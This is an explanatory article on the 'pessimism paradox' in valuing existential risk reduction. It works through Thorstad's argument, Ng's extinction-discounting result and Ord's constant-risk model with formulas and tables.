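# The pessimism paradox in the value of existential risk mitigation

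## Why greater danger might make safety worth less

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers and economists ask how much it is worth to make such a catastrophe less likely. Part of the answer seems to follow from the ordinary rule that a larger threat deserves more effort than a smaller one. A town on a floodplain, for example, has more reason to build a levee than a town on a hill. By the same rule, someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at one in five should care more about reducing it than someone who puts it at one in a thousand.

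The pessimism paradox is the result that, under some fairly natural assumptions, the rule that larger threats are more worth reducing fails for existential catastrophe. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng noticed the effect in 2016. The philosopher David Thorstad argued for it at length, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in a journal article, *High risk, low reward* (2023). Thorstad also wrote a short version for general readers, the blog post *High Risk, Low Reward*, which presents the rule as an "obvious truth" and then rejects it.

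If humanity gets safely through this century, it gains the rest of the century and whatever comes afterwards. That future is likely to be very long if the danger is low in every century, but short if the danger is high, because another catastrophe will probably arrive within a few hundred years. A pessimist therefore sees more danger to remove but a shorter future to gain by removing it, and the second effect can cancel or outweigh the first. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper adds that when the risk is already low, halving it reduces the probability of catastrophe only slightly, so the gain is limited there too.

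### A dangerous weekend and a dangerous year

*High risk, low reward* applies the argument to a single life, using an example that Thorstad credits to an anonymous referee. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long and happy life after that. It makes sense for them to spend a great deal on staying alive until Monday. Now suppose the 20% daily chance lasts for a whole year, with the same long and happy life afterward. This person will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, and Thorstad thinks they would do better to spend their money on making their remaining days good.

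The first person has a 64% chance of reaching Monday (0.8 × 0.8), and a bodyguard who removed all of Saturday's danger would raise it to 80%. The second person's chance of lasting 365 days is about 4 in 10³⁶. A bodyguard for one day would raise that by a quarter, to about 5 in 10³⁶, which is still practically zero.

On the first morning the two people are in the same danger, and they differ only in how many more such days they face. Most of the later dispute about humanity's case concerns this difference. The example also assumes that protection lasts only a day at a time. A cure that ended the danger for good would be worth almost any price to the second person.

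### The terms of the argument

The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. A 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. Expected value is the standard measure in decision theory for choices under uncertainty, and nearly everyone in this debate uses it.

*Existential risk* is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a stated period. The period matters because a 20% risk over a century is only about 0.2% a year. Extinction is the clearest example of such a catastrophe, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists others that analysts fear about as much, such as a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime or a war that leaves the survivors at subsistence level for good. Greaves adds that extinction must be premature to count, since physical limits make it inevitable eventually. Thorstad's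 models simplify this by treating every existential catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value after it.

*Per-century risk*, written *r*, is the probability of an existential catastrophe in a given century if none has happened before. If *r* is 20% in both this century and the next, the chance, as seen from today, that the catastrophe comes next century is 16%, because there is a 20% chance that it will have come already.

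A reduction in risk can be relative or absolute. A *relative reduction* removes a share of the existing risk, so removing a tenth of a 20% risk leaves 18%. An *absolute reduction* removes a number of percentage points, so removing one point from a 20% risk leaves 19%. "A 10% cut" could mean a fall from 20% to 18% or from 20% to 10%, and this ambiguity can seriously mislead people who compare reductions but start from different estimates of the risk. Halving a 20% risk removes ten points, while halving a 2% risk removes one, though Thorstad allows that halving the larger risk may well be harder.

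### How long a future constant danger allows

Suppose now that *r* is the same in every century, without end. The chance that humanity gets through the first *n* centuries is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find how many centuries humanity can expect to get through, one adds up these chances, because each century contributes one to the total if humanity survives it and nothing otherwise. At 20% the sum runs 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, and it comes to exactly four. The general formula is

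(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 0.1% per century the same formula gives 999. (Counting the century in which the catastrophe strikes would make these figures five and a thousand.)

| Risk in every century | Expected number of centuries survived | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 11% | 1 in 70,000 |
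| 1% | 99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99% | 95% |

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in nine of surviving another thousand years, roughly the time since the Norman conquest of England. Its chance of lasting 5,000 years, about the age of writing, is negligible. Even a 1% risk per century leaves humanity only about ten thousand years on average.

The philosopher Toby Ord has applied the same compounding to the past. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. As Ord explained in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), natural hazards such as asteroids can hardly pose a risk of 1% per century, because a species would be very unlikely to survive 2,000 such risks in a row. The chance would be about one in 540 million. A high constant risk makes long survival in the future unlikely for the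 same reason.

### Two claims that many people hold together

Thorstad names the two beliefs that the argument sets against each other. The *astronomical value thesis* is the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomically high value. *Existential risk pessimism* is the claim that existential risk is very high, for which Thorstad uses a working figure of 20%.

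The first claim has had prominent defenders. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have "enormous expected value". He had earlier argued in "Astronomical Waste" that for utilitarians of a certain kind, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, set out what they call the standard argument for longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most. The argument begins with the premise that the risks from technology are worryingly high, and two steps later it holds that even a tiny reduction in them has enormous expected value. Greaves and Tarsney take these premises for granted to see what follows, without claiming to be certain of them.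 The idea that existential risk should come before everything else has since lost some ground, even among people who care about the far future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues at length that other ways of shaping the far future can rival reducing existential risk, while still holding that reducing it is important.

Defenders of the thesis usually support it with an estimate of how many people are still to come. Greaves and Tarsney give 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end figure for the expected number of future lives, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill puts any reasonable estimate at 10²⁴ or more. At the current rate, about 13 billion children are born in a century, so the four centuries expected in the first row of the table would add about 50 billion lives, and 10¹⁶ is 200,000 times as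 many. A 20% risk in every century is therefore inconsistent with 10¹⁶ expected lives, unless the population grows enormously within a few hundred years.

Pessimism rests on a few estimates that Thorstad quotes. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, put the existential risk this century at about one in six. Participants surveyed at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100, with superintelligent AI and weapons made by molecular nanotechnology as the largest single risks, at 5% each. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, called the survey informal and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Thorstad also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation an even chance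 of collapsing by 2100, though humanity might recover from collapse, unlike extinction.

All of these figures predate ChatGPT and are best read as historical estimates. Ord has since reassessed the main dangers in *The Precipice Revisited*, concluding that the risk from climate change has fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons has risen.

These estimates also cover only the period up to about 2100. If a one-in-six risk held in every century, humanity could expect to survive five centuries and would have about one chance in 9,000 of surviving fifty. Ord wrote that "we cannot survive many centuries with risk like this" and concluded that the present level of risk must be temporary, because humanity will either reduce it or destroy itself. Ord expected the risk to rise further in later centuries if nothing changed, but thought it likely that people would meet the challenge, and said that *The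 Precipice* was not a pessimistic book.

Thorstad's wording shifts between a weaker and a stronger kind of pessimism. In the two papers, pessimism is a claim about this century, but in the blog post it is a claim about "per-century levels" of risk, which readers would naturally take to include later centuries. Only the stronger claim produces the short futures in the table. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it, humanity could expect to survive 800 centuries, compared with four if the risk stayed at 20%. A pessimist like Ord can therefore accept all the arithmetic so far and still expect a very long future. Thorstad recognizes this, but replies that a steep and lasting fall in risk is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

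### What Thorstad concedes

Many critics of the astronomical value thesis attack its ethics. Some reject expected value as a guide when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes vast. Others reject totalism, the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total well-being across everyone who ever lives. On that view, extra people with good lives make the world better, so extinction, which prevents all of them from existing, is enormously bad. Greaves notes that this is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, according to which, roughly, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people, and the mere absence of people who never come to exist is no loss.

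Thorstad uses none of these objections. The argument works with ordinary expected value and is compatible with totalism, and Thorstad's stated aim in the 2022 working paper is to meet the pessimist "on her own turf". The argument is interesting largely because it applies even to people who think that more good lives are better and that a small chance of a vast gain should count at its full expected value. To reject the conclusion, they have to dispute an assumption about how risk changes over time or how present actions can affect it, rather than a moral outlook they do not share.

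The conclusion is also narrower than the paradox may suggest, because it applies only to value from the far future. The deaths of eight billion living people would be just as terrible. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to prevent catastrophe may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today, and that such work could be quite valuable at present levels of spending. Ord has complained that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe, and Thorstad sympathizes somewhat.

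## Extinction risk as a discount rate, and Ng's result of 2016

Economists were discounting the future in this way long before anyone wrote about the paradox. Discounting a benefit means counting it for less the later it arrives. At a rate of 5% a year, a benefit due next year counts for 1/1.05 of its size, and one due in a hundred years counts for less than a hundredth.

Some economists, from Frank Ramsey to Nicholas Stern, have rejected discounting future people's welfare because it looks like prejudice against the unborn. Extinction risk gives a reason to discount that a perfectly impartial person could accept. If the chance of extinction is δ each year, the probability that people will exist *t* years from now is (1 − δ)ᵗ. The expected value of their welfare is its full value multiplied by that probability, and a discount rate of δ would reduce it by almost exactly the same factor. (The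 exact equivalent is δ/(1 − δ), but at a risk of one in a thousand a year the difference is one in a million.) The discount rate is constant if the annual risk is constant, and otherwise rises or falls with it.

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) derives this equivalence in a model of climate policy. The model gives no generation less weight merely for coming later, but the risk of extinction enters its equations where a preference for the present would. Méjean and colleagues call the resulting rate "endogenous" because climate policy can change the chance of extinction, and therefore the rate. The rate also depends on population ethics. Maximizing total welfare means weighting each generation by the chance that it will exist, while maximizing average welfare means giving later generations less weight than that.

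### Stern's rate and Ng's

The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility of extinction. Ng agreed in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016) that uncertainty about survival is the only good reason to discount welfare, but put the rate at 0.01% a year or less. The table compares both figures with Thorstad's 20% a century.

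| Extinction risk per year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (20% a century) | 80% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | 450 years |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% (Ng's upper limit) | 99% | 90% | 37% | 10,000 years |

Stern's rate amounts to a risk of nearly 10% a century, about half the pessimist's figure. Ng's upper limit makes the expected future ten times as long as Stern's rate does. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online critique of Thorstad, adds that someone who finds Stern and Ng equally credible should end up much closer to Ng's rate. This effect of averaging matters more the further ahead one looks.

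Ng's case for so low a figure is stronger for natural hazards than for human-made ones, whose risk is harder to fit under 0.01%. *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (Ng 2018), a lecture given in Oxford, treats natural hazards as minor. Asteroid impacts that cause worldwide damage, though not enough to threaten human survival, occur about once in 120,000 years. Ng also considers an argument for a much higher rate, based on the Fermi paradox. The galaxy has billions of planets but shows no sign of other civilizations, perhaps because civilizations usually destroy themselves soon after reaching humanity's present stage. Ng answers that distance could explain the silence, since most civilizations in the galaxy would need tens of thousands of years or more to reach Earth. Ng adds that δ can stay small if people act responsibly over the next century or two.

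The low rate therefore partly reflects a forecast that humanity will behave well. Elsewhere in the lecture, Ng says only that the chance of surviving more than 200 years is "much higher than 50%", whereas an annual rate of 0.01% implies a 98% chance.

### The much higher rate on consumption

Ng's 0.01% applies to welfare. For consumption, meaning the goods and services people can buy, economists commonly use 3 to 5% a year, and Ng has no quarrel with that. The two rates are connected by a formula that goes back to Ramsey:

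*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate on consumption, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1.5, the term η*g* alone is 3%. Most of the usual rate therefore reflects the expectation that future people will be richer and need an extra dollar less, which is unrelated to whether they will exist.

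The present value of distant benefits depends heavily on the discount rate. In Ng's example, a benefit worth $10,000 arrives every year forever, beginning 201 years from now. The whole stream is worth $11.56 today at a rate of 5%, but about $98 million at 0.01%. Ng accepts that analysts make no great mistake by ignoring everything after the next century or two if they are only deciding how much consumption to shift from the present to the future. The mistake is enormous if the question is whether later generations exist at all, because extinction would deprive them of their whole lives and not just a few dollars of income.

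Weighing the two losses means comparing the total welfare in people's lives with the welfare they get from a little more consumption. *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance* (Ng 2011) draws on happiness research, which suggests that the second is small relative to the first. Most people are fairly happy, and beyond a modest level of comfort extra consumption adds little. In the lecture, Ng supposes that heavy spending on the environment slows growth from 1.5% to 1.4% a year. After 300 years, people would be about 65 times as rich as today instead of 87 times. Ng thinks this is a small loss in return for making it more likely that they are born. In simulations by Méjean and colleagues, the risk of extinction likewise did more than ordinary climate damage to determine which policy came out best.

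### When something else may kill you first

Health economists had already asked whether one danger makes it less worthwhile to fight another. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, started from the fact that a person dies only once, of whichever cause comes first. If someone knows that heart disease will kill them at 60 and cancer at 75, money spent on postponing the cancer is wasted. But if a new drug postpones the heart disease until 80, the cancer will kill them first, and postponing it becomes worth paying for.

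People who reason like this will spend to bring their various causes of death level with one another, and a program against one disease will encourage them to protect themselves against the rest. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), looked for this effect in the United Nations' childhood vaccination program and found evidence of spillovers to causes of death linked to the targeted disease only through people's behavior, not through biology. Conversely, a worse threat from one cause weakens the incentive to prevent another.

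Real people do not know their dates of death, and Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, denied that the argument carries over to them. If each cause of death has a constant yearly probability, or hazard, written λ, life expectancy is

1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

Suppose two causes of extinction have hazards of 2% and 1% a year. Humanity would survive another 50 years on average if it faced only the first, 100 years if it faced only the second, and 33 years if it faced both. Halving the smaller hazard raises the last figure to 40 years, so reducing it still helps even though the larger hazard remains more pressing.

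Chang still found it plausible that different kinds of prevention support one another, provided that each makes the others more effective at lengthening life, and by enough to outweigh the value of other uses of the money. Spending on prevention leaves less to live on, and extra years are worth less if the person has less to spend in each. If this condition fails, people may respond to cheaper protection against one disease by buying less protection against another.

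Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, approached the matter through willingness to pay. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which someone will trade money for small reductions in the risk of dying. For a person who would pay $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, it is $5 million. They found that background mortality, the risk of death from causes other than the one in question, lowers this value under what they call reasonable assumptions about attitudes to financial risk, both for money the person lives to spend and for money left to heirs. The effect of background risks can be substantial when they are large but is negligible when they are small.

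Economists call this the "why bother" effect: there is less point in escaping one danger if another is waiting. It competes with a "dead-anyway" effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, identified. People in great danger may pay more for safety, because they are unlikely to live to spend the money on anything else. The standard formula, as Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk*, present it, makes this visible:

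value of a statistical life = (*u*ₐ − *u*ᵈ) / [(1 − *p*)*u*ₐ′ + *p* *u*ᵈ′]

The numerator is the difference in well-being between living and dying. The denominator is what an extra dollar is worth on average, given a probability *p* of death, where *u*ₐ′ is its worth to a living person and *u*ᵈ′ is its worth as a bequest. Since an extra dollar is normally worth more to the living, a higher *p* reduces the denominator and raises the value.

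A separate background risk *q* of dying in the same period multiplies both the benefit of escaping the original danger and the chance of being alive to enjoy the money by 1 − *q*. For someone with no interest in heirs, these effects cancel exactly, and willingness to pay does not change. If the money keeps some worth after death, they no longer cancel, and willingness to pay falls. Humanity resembles the person with heirs, even though extinction leaves none, because it could enjoy today the resources it might devote to preventing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe next century would not take that enjoyment away.

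There is some evidence that perceiving a high risk can make people value risk reduction either more or less. DeShazo and Cameron, in *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay for Morbidity*, asked more than 1,600 Americans to choose between programs that would reduce their risks from major illnesses. People wanted a program more when they thought they were at high risk of the illness it targeted, and less when they thought they were at high risk of other illnesses. The choices were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence of what people would actually buy than real purchases would be.

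### Ng's two kinds of danger

Ng's 2016 result has much the same structure, with humanity in place of the patient. In the abstract, Ng writes that a higher probability of extinction may, unexpectedly, either increase or decrease willingness to reduce that probability, and says the article gives precise conditions for each case. The 2018 lecture explains the reasoning in words.

Some extinction risks, such as a collision with a very large object from space, are mostly beyond human control. When these risks rise, the discount rate on future welfare rises too, and any sacrifice for the future becomes less worthwhile. Other risks come from human activity, and people can reduce them. A rise in these also makes the future less certain, but it leaves more risk to remove. Ng complains that most economic analyses miss this possibility because they take the discount rate as given. Such analyses treat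 every rise in extinction risk as a reason to do less, even when the proposed policy could reverse it.

Ng's example is a house threatened by bushfire. The more likely the house is to burn, the less sense it makes to spend money on interior decoration, which would burn with it, and the more sense it makes to clear the surrounding vegetation. Suppose decoration would be worth $10,000 if the house survives. Its expected value falls from $9,900 at a 1% risk of fire to $5,000 at a 50% risk. Suppose also that clearing the vegetation halves the risk to a house worth $400,000. Clearing is then worth $2,000 at a 1% risk and $100,000 at a 50% risk.

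So far the example follows the ordinary rule about threats. In a footnote to the lecture, however, Ng notes that the benefits of reducing the danger also become less certain as the danger increases, so the net outcome "may go either way". This hardly matters in a single fire season, but it does if the same danger returns every summer or the house also stands on a crumbling cliff, because saving a house this year is worth less if it will probably be gone soon after.

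### An illustration of the turning point

A small model can show how the two effects trade off. It is an illustration, and not a reconstruction of Ng's conditions. Let humanity face two constant risks per century: a risk *e* that nobody can control, and a risk *a* that people can reduce. As in Chang's formula for life expectancy, the hazards add up, so humanity can expect to last 1/(*e* + *a*) centuries. Let each century be worth *v*. A measure now removes a small share *k* of the reducible risk, in this century and in every later one. Its value is approximately

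*k* × *v* × *a*/(*e* + *a*)².

The formula can be read as the product of two fractions. The first, *a*/(*e* + *a*), is the reducible share of the total danger, and it determines the percentage by which the measure lengthens the future. The second, 1/(*e* + *a*), is the length of the future to which that percentage applies. When *a* is small, increasing it raises the reducible share quickly and shortens the future only a little. When *a* is already large, the reducible share is close to 100% and can barely grow, but the future keeps getting shorter. The value of the measure therefore rises with *a* until *a* equals *e*, and then falls.

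In the next table the uncontrollable risk is 1% per century.

| Reducible risk per century | Expected future | Gain from removing 1% of the reducible risk | Gain from removing all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 centuries | 8 years | 900 years |
| 0.5% | 67 centuries | 22 years | 3,300 years |
| 1% | 50 centuries | 25 years | 5,000 years |
| 2% | 33 centuries | 22 years | 6,700 years |
| 5% | 17 centuries | 14 years | 8,300 years |
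| 20% | 5 centuries | 5 years | 9,500 years |

A small proportional cut is worth about as much at a reducible risk of 0.5% as at 2%, and much less at 20%. But the gain from removing the reducible risk completely never falls as that risk rises, because only the uncontrollable 1% remains afterwards. In general, the stronger the measure, the higher the reducible risk at which its value starts to fall. This turning point is about 1.4 times *e* for a measure that removes half of the reducible risk, and ten times *e* for one that removes 99%.

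More uncontrollable risk always lowers the value. With the reducible risk at 1%, raising *e* from 1% to 10% cuts the gain from the small measure from 25 years to about ten months. What counts as uncontrollable depends on the measure. For an asteroid defense, the risk of nuclear war belongs in *e* because the defense doesn't reduce it. If there were no uncontrollable risk, the value would be *k* × *v*/*a*. It would then fall as the danger rose, because the measure would lengthen the future by the same small percentage, but that future would be shorter.

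The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the measure lasts forever, that neither risk changes on its own, and that reducing a large risk by a tenth costs no more than reducing a small one by a tenth. If the protection lasts only one century, the formula is different.

### Why Ng still called for strong action

Ng did not draw a pessimistic conclusion from this. In the lecture, Ng describes avoiding extinction as the world's top priority and calls for more effort to reduce the risk. Ng estimates that the benefits are "many thousand times the costs" over a wide range of assumptions. The main proposal is to tax pollution and greenhouse gases.

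This is consistent with Ng's 2016 result, because the size of prevention's value is a separate question from whether a small increase in danger would raise or lower it. Suppose half of all extinction risk is reducible, and a measure permanently removes 1% of that half. In the model above, the measure adds about 50 years to humanity's expected future at Ng's rate of 0.01% a year, 5 years at Stern's 0.1%, and 2.5 years at a constant 20% a century. At Ng's rate, the future is so long that even a slight improvement in its prospects is worth a great deal, whichever side of the turning point humanity is on.

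Ng's case for strong action therefore depends heavily on the low rate. Ng also assumes that a future without extinction would be far better than the present because of advances such as genetic engineering and brain stimulation. These gains can partly offset the effect of a higher rate, but only if people survive long enough to enjoy them.

Ng was mainly concerned with catastrophic climate change. In 2018 Ng doubted that artificial intelligence should be a current priority, expecting that machines would need at least many centuries to acquire feelings and real motives, if they ever did, and that people could handle lesser mishaps more easily. Someone who now puts the risk from AI at 10% this century cannot simply adopt Ng's discount rate along with Ng's conclusion, because 10% a century is slightly more than Stern's rate and over ten times Ng's. That person has to expect the danger to pass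 in order to count on the long future that Ng assumed.

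## Ord's constant-risk model, 2017 to 2020

Many efforts to prevent a catastrophe protect people only for a while. Treaties lapse, vaccine stockpiles expire, and later generations face dangers of their own. Toby Ord built a simple model of such temporary protection, and Thorstad's argument starts from it.

The model predates the debate about it. *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (Ord 2014), an unpublished draft of about 3,000 words, described a "simple and natural model" in which reducing existential risk has a value that is "large, but not overwhelming". Thomas Adamczewski, then an undergraduate, made the model public at the end of 2017 in *The expected value of the long-term future* (Adamczewski 2017), which explained it in about 7,000 words and added some extensions. A version from January 2018 is under the name Thomas M. Sittler (Sittler 2018). Ord published a very short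 account in 2020 as Appendix E of *The Precipice*.

In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad called this the Ord-Adamczewski model. Adamczewski publicly declined the credit, saying that the model was definitely Ord's and that the 2017 article had mainly explained it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad credits Ord alone.

### From three assumptions to a formula

The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*. It also treats every catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

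Let V[W] be the expected value of the world as it stands at the start of this century. It is the earlier sum of humanity's chances of surviving one century, two centuries and so on, with each chance multiplied by *v*:

V[W] = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …

Everything after the first term is the whole series over again, multiplied by 1 − *r*. The sum can therefore be written as

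V[W] = *v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)V[W].

Subtracting (1 − *r*)V[W] from both sides leaves *r*V[W] = *v*(1 − *r*), and dividing by *r* gives

V[W] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century the world is worth 4*v*, and at 0.2% it is worth 499*v*.

The series repeats itself because people who reach the end of a century are exactly where their ancestors were at its start. They face the same risk, and they are no closer to safety than before. If *F* stands for the expected value of this century and all later ones, given that humanity survives this century, then *F* consists of one century already secured plus the same prospects again:

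*F* = *v* + V[W] = *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.

So survival is worth five centuries at a risk of 20%, and 500 at a risk of 0.2%.

### Removing a share of the risk

Suppose now that some action removes a share *f* of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Multiplying that extra chance by what survival is worth gives the value of the action, V[X]:

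V[X] = *fr* × *F* = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out of the formula. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a person might remove 50 times as much risk, but the future saved would be a fiftieth of the size (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*).

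Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century. Humanity would be certain to survive until about 2100, but would then face the same odds as today.

One century of human existence still has great value. Removing a thousandth of this century's risk would be worth about five weeks of human existence, whatever the level of risk. With about 13 billion births per century, that is equivalent to 13 million additional lives.

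### Removing percentage points

The result changes if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points. For an absolute cut of size *d*, the chance of survival rises by *d*, and the value is

V[X] = *d* × *F* = *dv*/*r*.

This time *r* stays in the denominator, so a higher risk makes the cut less valuable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × 5 centuries, or six months, if the risk is 20% in every century. If the risk is 0.2% in every century, the same cut is worth 0.001 × 500 centuries, or fifty years.

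| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century (*F*) | Halving this century's risk | Removing 0.1 percentage points from this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 50 years | 6 months |
| 2% | 50 centuries | 50 years | 5 years |
| 0.2% | 500 centuries | 50 years | 50 years |

Pessimism makes no difference to the value of halving the risk, but it reduces the value of the fixed cut a hundredfold.

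The optimist's advantage is limited, however, because someone who puts the risk at 0.2% can make only two such cuts before it reaches zero, while someone who puts it at 20% can make 200. In both cases, all the cuts together are worth one century.

Adamczewski also wrote the model with separate symbols for this century's risk and the risk in later centuries. In that version, the value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point depends only on the later risk. High risk today lowers that value in Ord's model only because the model keeps risk the same in every century.

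### What Ord concluded

Ord's draft was partly a correction to a cruder calculation, which Ord called the trivial model. It multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential, *A*, by the chance that humanity gets there:

V = (1 − *R*)*A*

Here *R* is the total risk of failure over all time. Since *A* may be immense, even a tiny reduction in *R* appears to be worth more than almost anything else. Adamczewski objected that this calculation assigns no value to partial success, such as a civilization that lasts a thousand centuries and then dies out. People who use it may also mistakenly substitute this century's risk for *R*, as if surviving the next hundred years would secure the whole future.

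The error can be very large. If 10¹⁶ future lives depended on surviving this century, a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of survival would be worth ten billion lives. With a constant risk of 20% per century and the present birth rate, the same increase would be worth 65,000 lives.

Ord argued in his draft, as Adamczewski quotes it, that for proportional cuts in risk "there is no sweet spot between these extremes." No middling level of risk leaves both a long future and a large danger to remove. Ord also thought that the benefit was roughly in keeping with the difficulty of achieving it. To halve the risk this century, people might have to give up new technologies or live with much stronger surveillance. Gaining half a century of extra civilization in return is an ordinary kind of trade-off, though a very large one.

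In the interview with Robert Wiblin and Arden Koehler, Ord used the model to question the arguments of both skeptics and his own allies. People who doubt that existential risk deserves much work usually say that the risk is small, and forget that a small risk makes survival more valuable. Ord's allies usually say that the risk is high, and he suspected a mistake in their reasoning too. Wiblin liked the argument as a reply to skeptics, but Koehler found it suspicious.

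Koehler had some reason to be suspicious, because the model's results are strange at very low risks. Suppose the risk is one in a million per century. Halving it is still worth fifty years, although this changes the chance of surviving this century by only one in two million. The value is that high because the model expects the future to last 100 million years, with every century as dangerous and as good as this one. Few people would trust the assumptions that far, and it is hard to believe that halving such a small risk would cost the same as halving a risk of 20%.

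Ord used the model as a starting point, as Ord said economists would, and did not think it described humanity's real situation. Ord kept it simple to reassure people who might suspect that a more elaborate model had been built to give the desired answer. Ord wanted to relax two of its features in particular.

One was the constant risk, which might instead fall. Humanity might reach technological maturity, having invented and survived every feasible major technology, so that no new inventions remained to threaten it. Or it might settle around many stars, so that a local disaster could no longer destroy everyone. Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that if the risk falls for reasons like these, then, as intuition suggests, reducing risk matters more when the present risk is higher, and its value can be overwhelming.

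The other was the assumption that protection ends with the century. Ord thought that lessons from nuclear arms control might carry over to later dangers, as might stable institutions for managing risk and basic research on existential risk. Dropping this assumption makes reducing risk more valuable, but the increase is larger for optimists, who think the risk is low. Halving the risk in every century adds two centuries to humanity's expected lifespan if the risk is 50%, and 100 centuries if it is 1%.

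### What a sum of money buys

In the constant-risk model, pessimism does not change the value of mitigation if one compares reductions by equal shares of the risk, but lowers it if one compares reductions by equal numbers of percentage points. Donors and governments spend money rather than buy either kind of reduction directly, so the useful comparison is between what the same sum would achieve at different levels of risk.

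Suppose a given sum removes *d* percentage points of risk, where *d* may vary with the risk *r*. Its value is *v* × *d*/*r*, so pessimism raises the value of spending only if *d* grows faster than *r*. If the risk doubles, the sum must remove more than twice as many points for its value to rise. The value stays the same if the sum removes exactly twice as many points, and falls if it removes fewer.

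Ord assumed exact proportionality. According to a comment on *The expected value of the long-term future*, the forum post announcing Adamczewski's article, the draft suggested that halving the risk would be about equally difficult whatever its starting level. This is more plausible than a fixed price per percentage point, since the last few points are likely to be the hardest to remove. But the commenter noticed that this assumption is hard to reconcile with Adamczewski's formula if each unit of *f* costs the same, because removing the second half of the risk would then cost no more than removing the first. If each successive halving costs the same, the first is worth 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, and no amount of money brings the risk to zero.

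Koehler doubted the proportionality. A very high risk might mean that people were doing something stupid that could be easy to stop, so halving a large risk could be cheaper than halving a small one. If the same money could cut a 20% risk to 15% but a 2% risk only to 1.9%, spending it would be worth 25 years in the first case and five in the second, and the pessimist would have five times as much reason to spend it.

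Ord replied that a given proportional change in risk was probably about equally easy at most levels of risk, but that a risk of 99.999% would suggest that several causes were each enough to bring about the catastrophe, making it harder to prevent. He recommended measuring progress in log odds, a scale on which the same effort multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting risk. For example, a 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, and halving them gives 1 to 8, or a risk of about 11%.

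In the constant-risk model with Ord's log-odds scale, higher risk reduces the value of mitigation slightly at first and then sharply. An effort that halves the odds of catastrophe this century is worth 50 years if the risk is 0.2%, 44 years if it is 20%, 33 years if it is 50%, and one year if it is 99%. If the log-odds scale is right, Ord's simpler rule is a fair approximation at the working figure of 20%.

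Spending usually goes to particular dangers, though, so its value depends on which risks the pessimist thinks are high. For example, a program might halve the risk from engineered pandemics for one century. If pandemics and all other dangers combined each contribute 1% per century, the program removes a quarter of the total risk that century and is worth 25 years. It is worth 47.5 years if pandemics contribute 19% and the other dangers 1%, but only 2.5 years if those figures are reversed.

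A higher estimate of pandemic risk therefore raises the value of this program, while a higher estimate of other risks lowers it. The value keeps rising with pandemic risk, whereas the value of a small, permanent proportional cut would eventually fall. A temporary program is worth the share of total risk it targets multiplied by a fixed span of time, but the value of a permanent one also depends on how long the future is.

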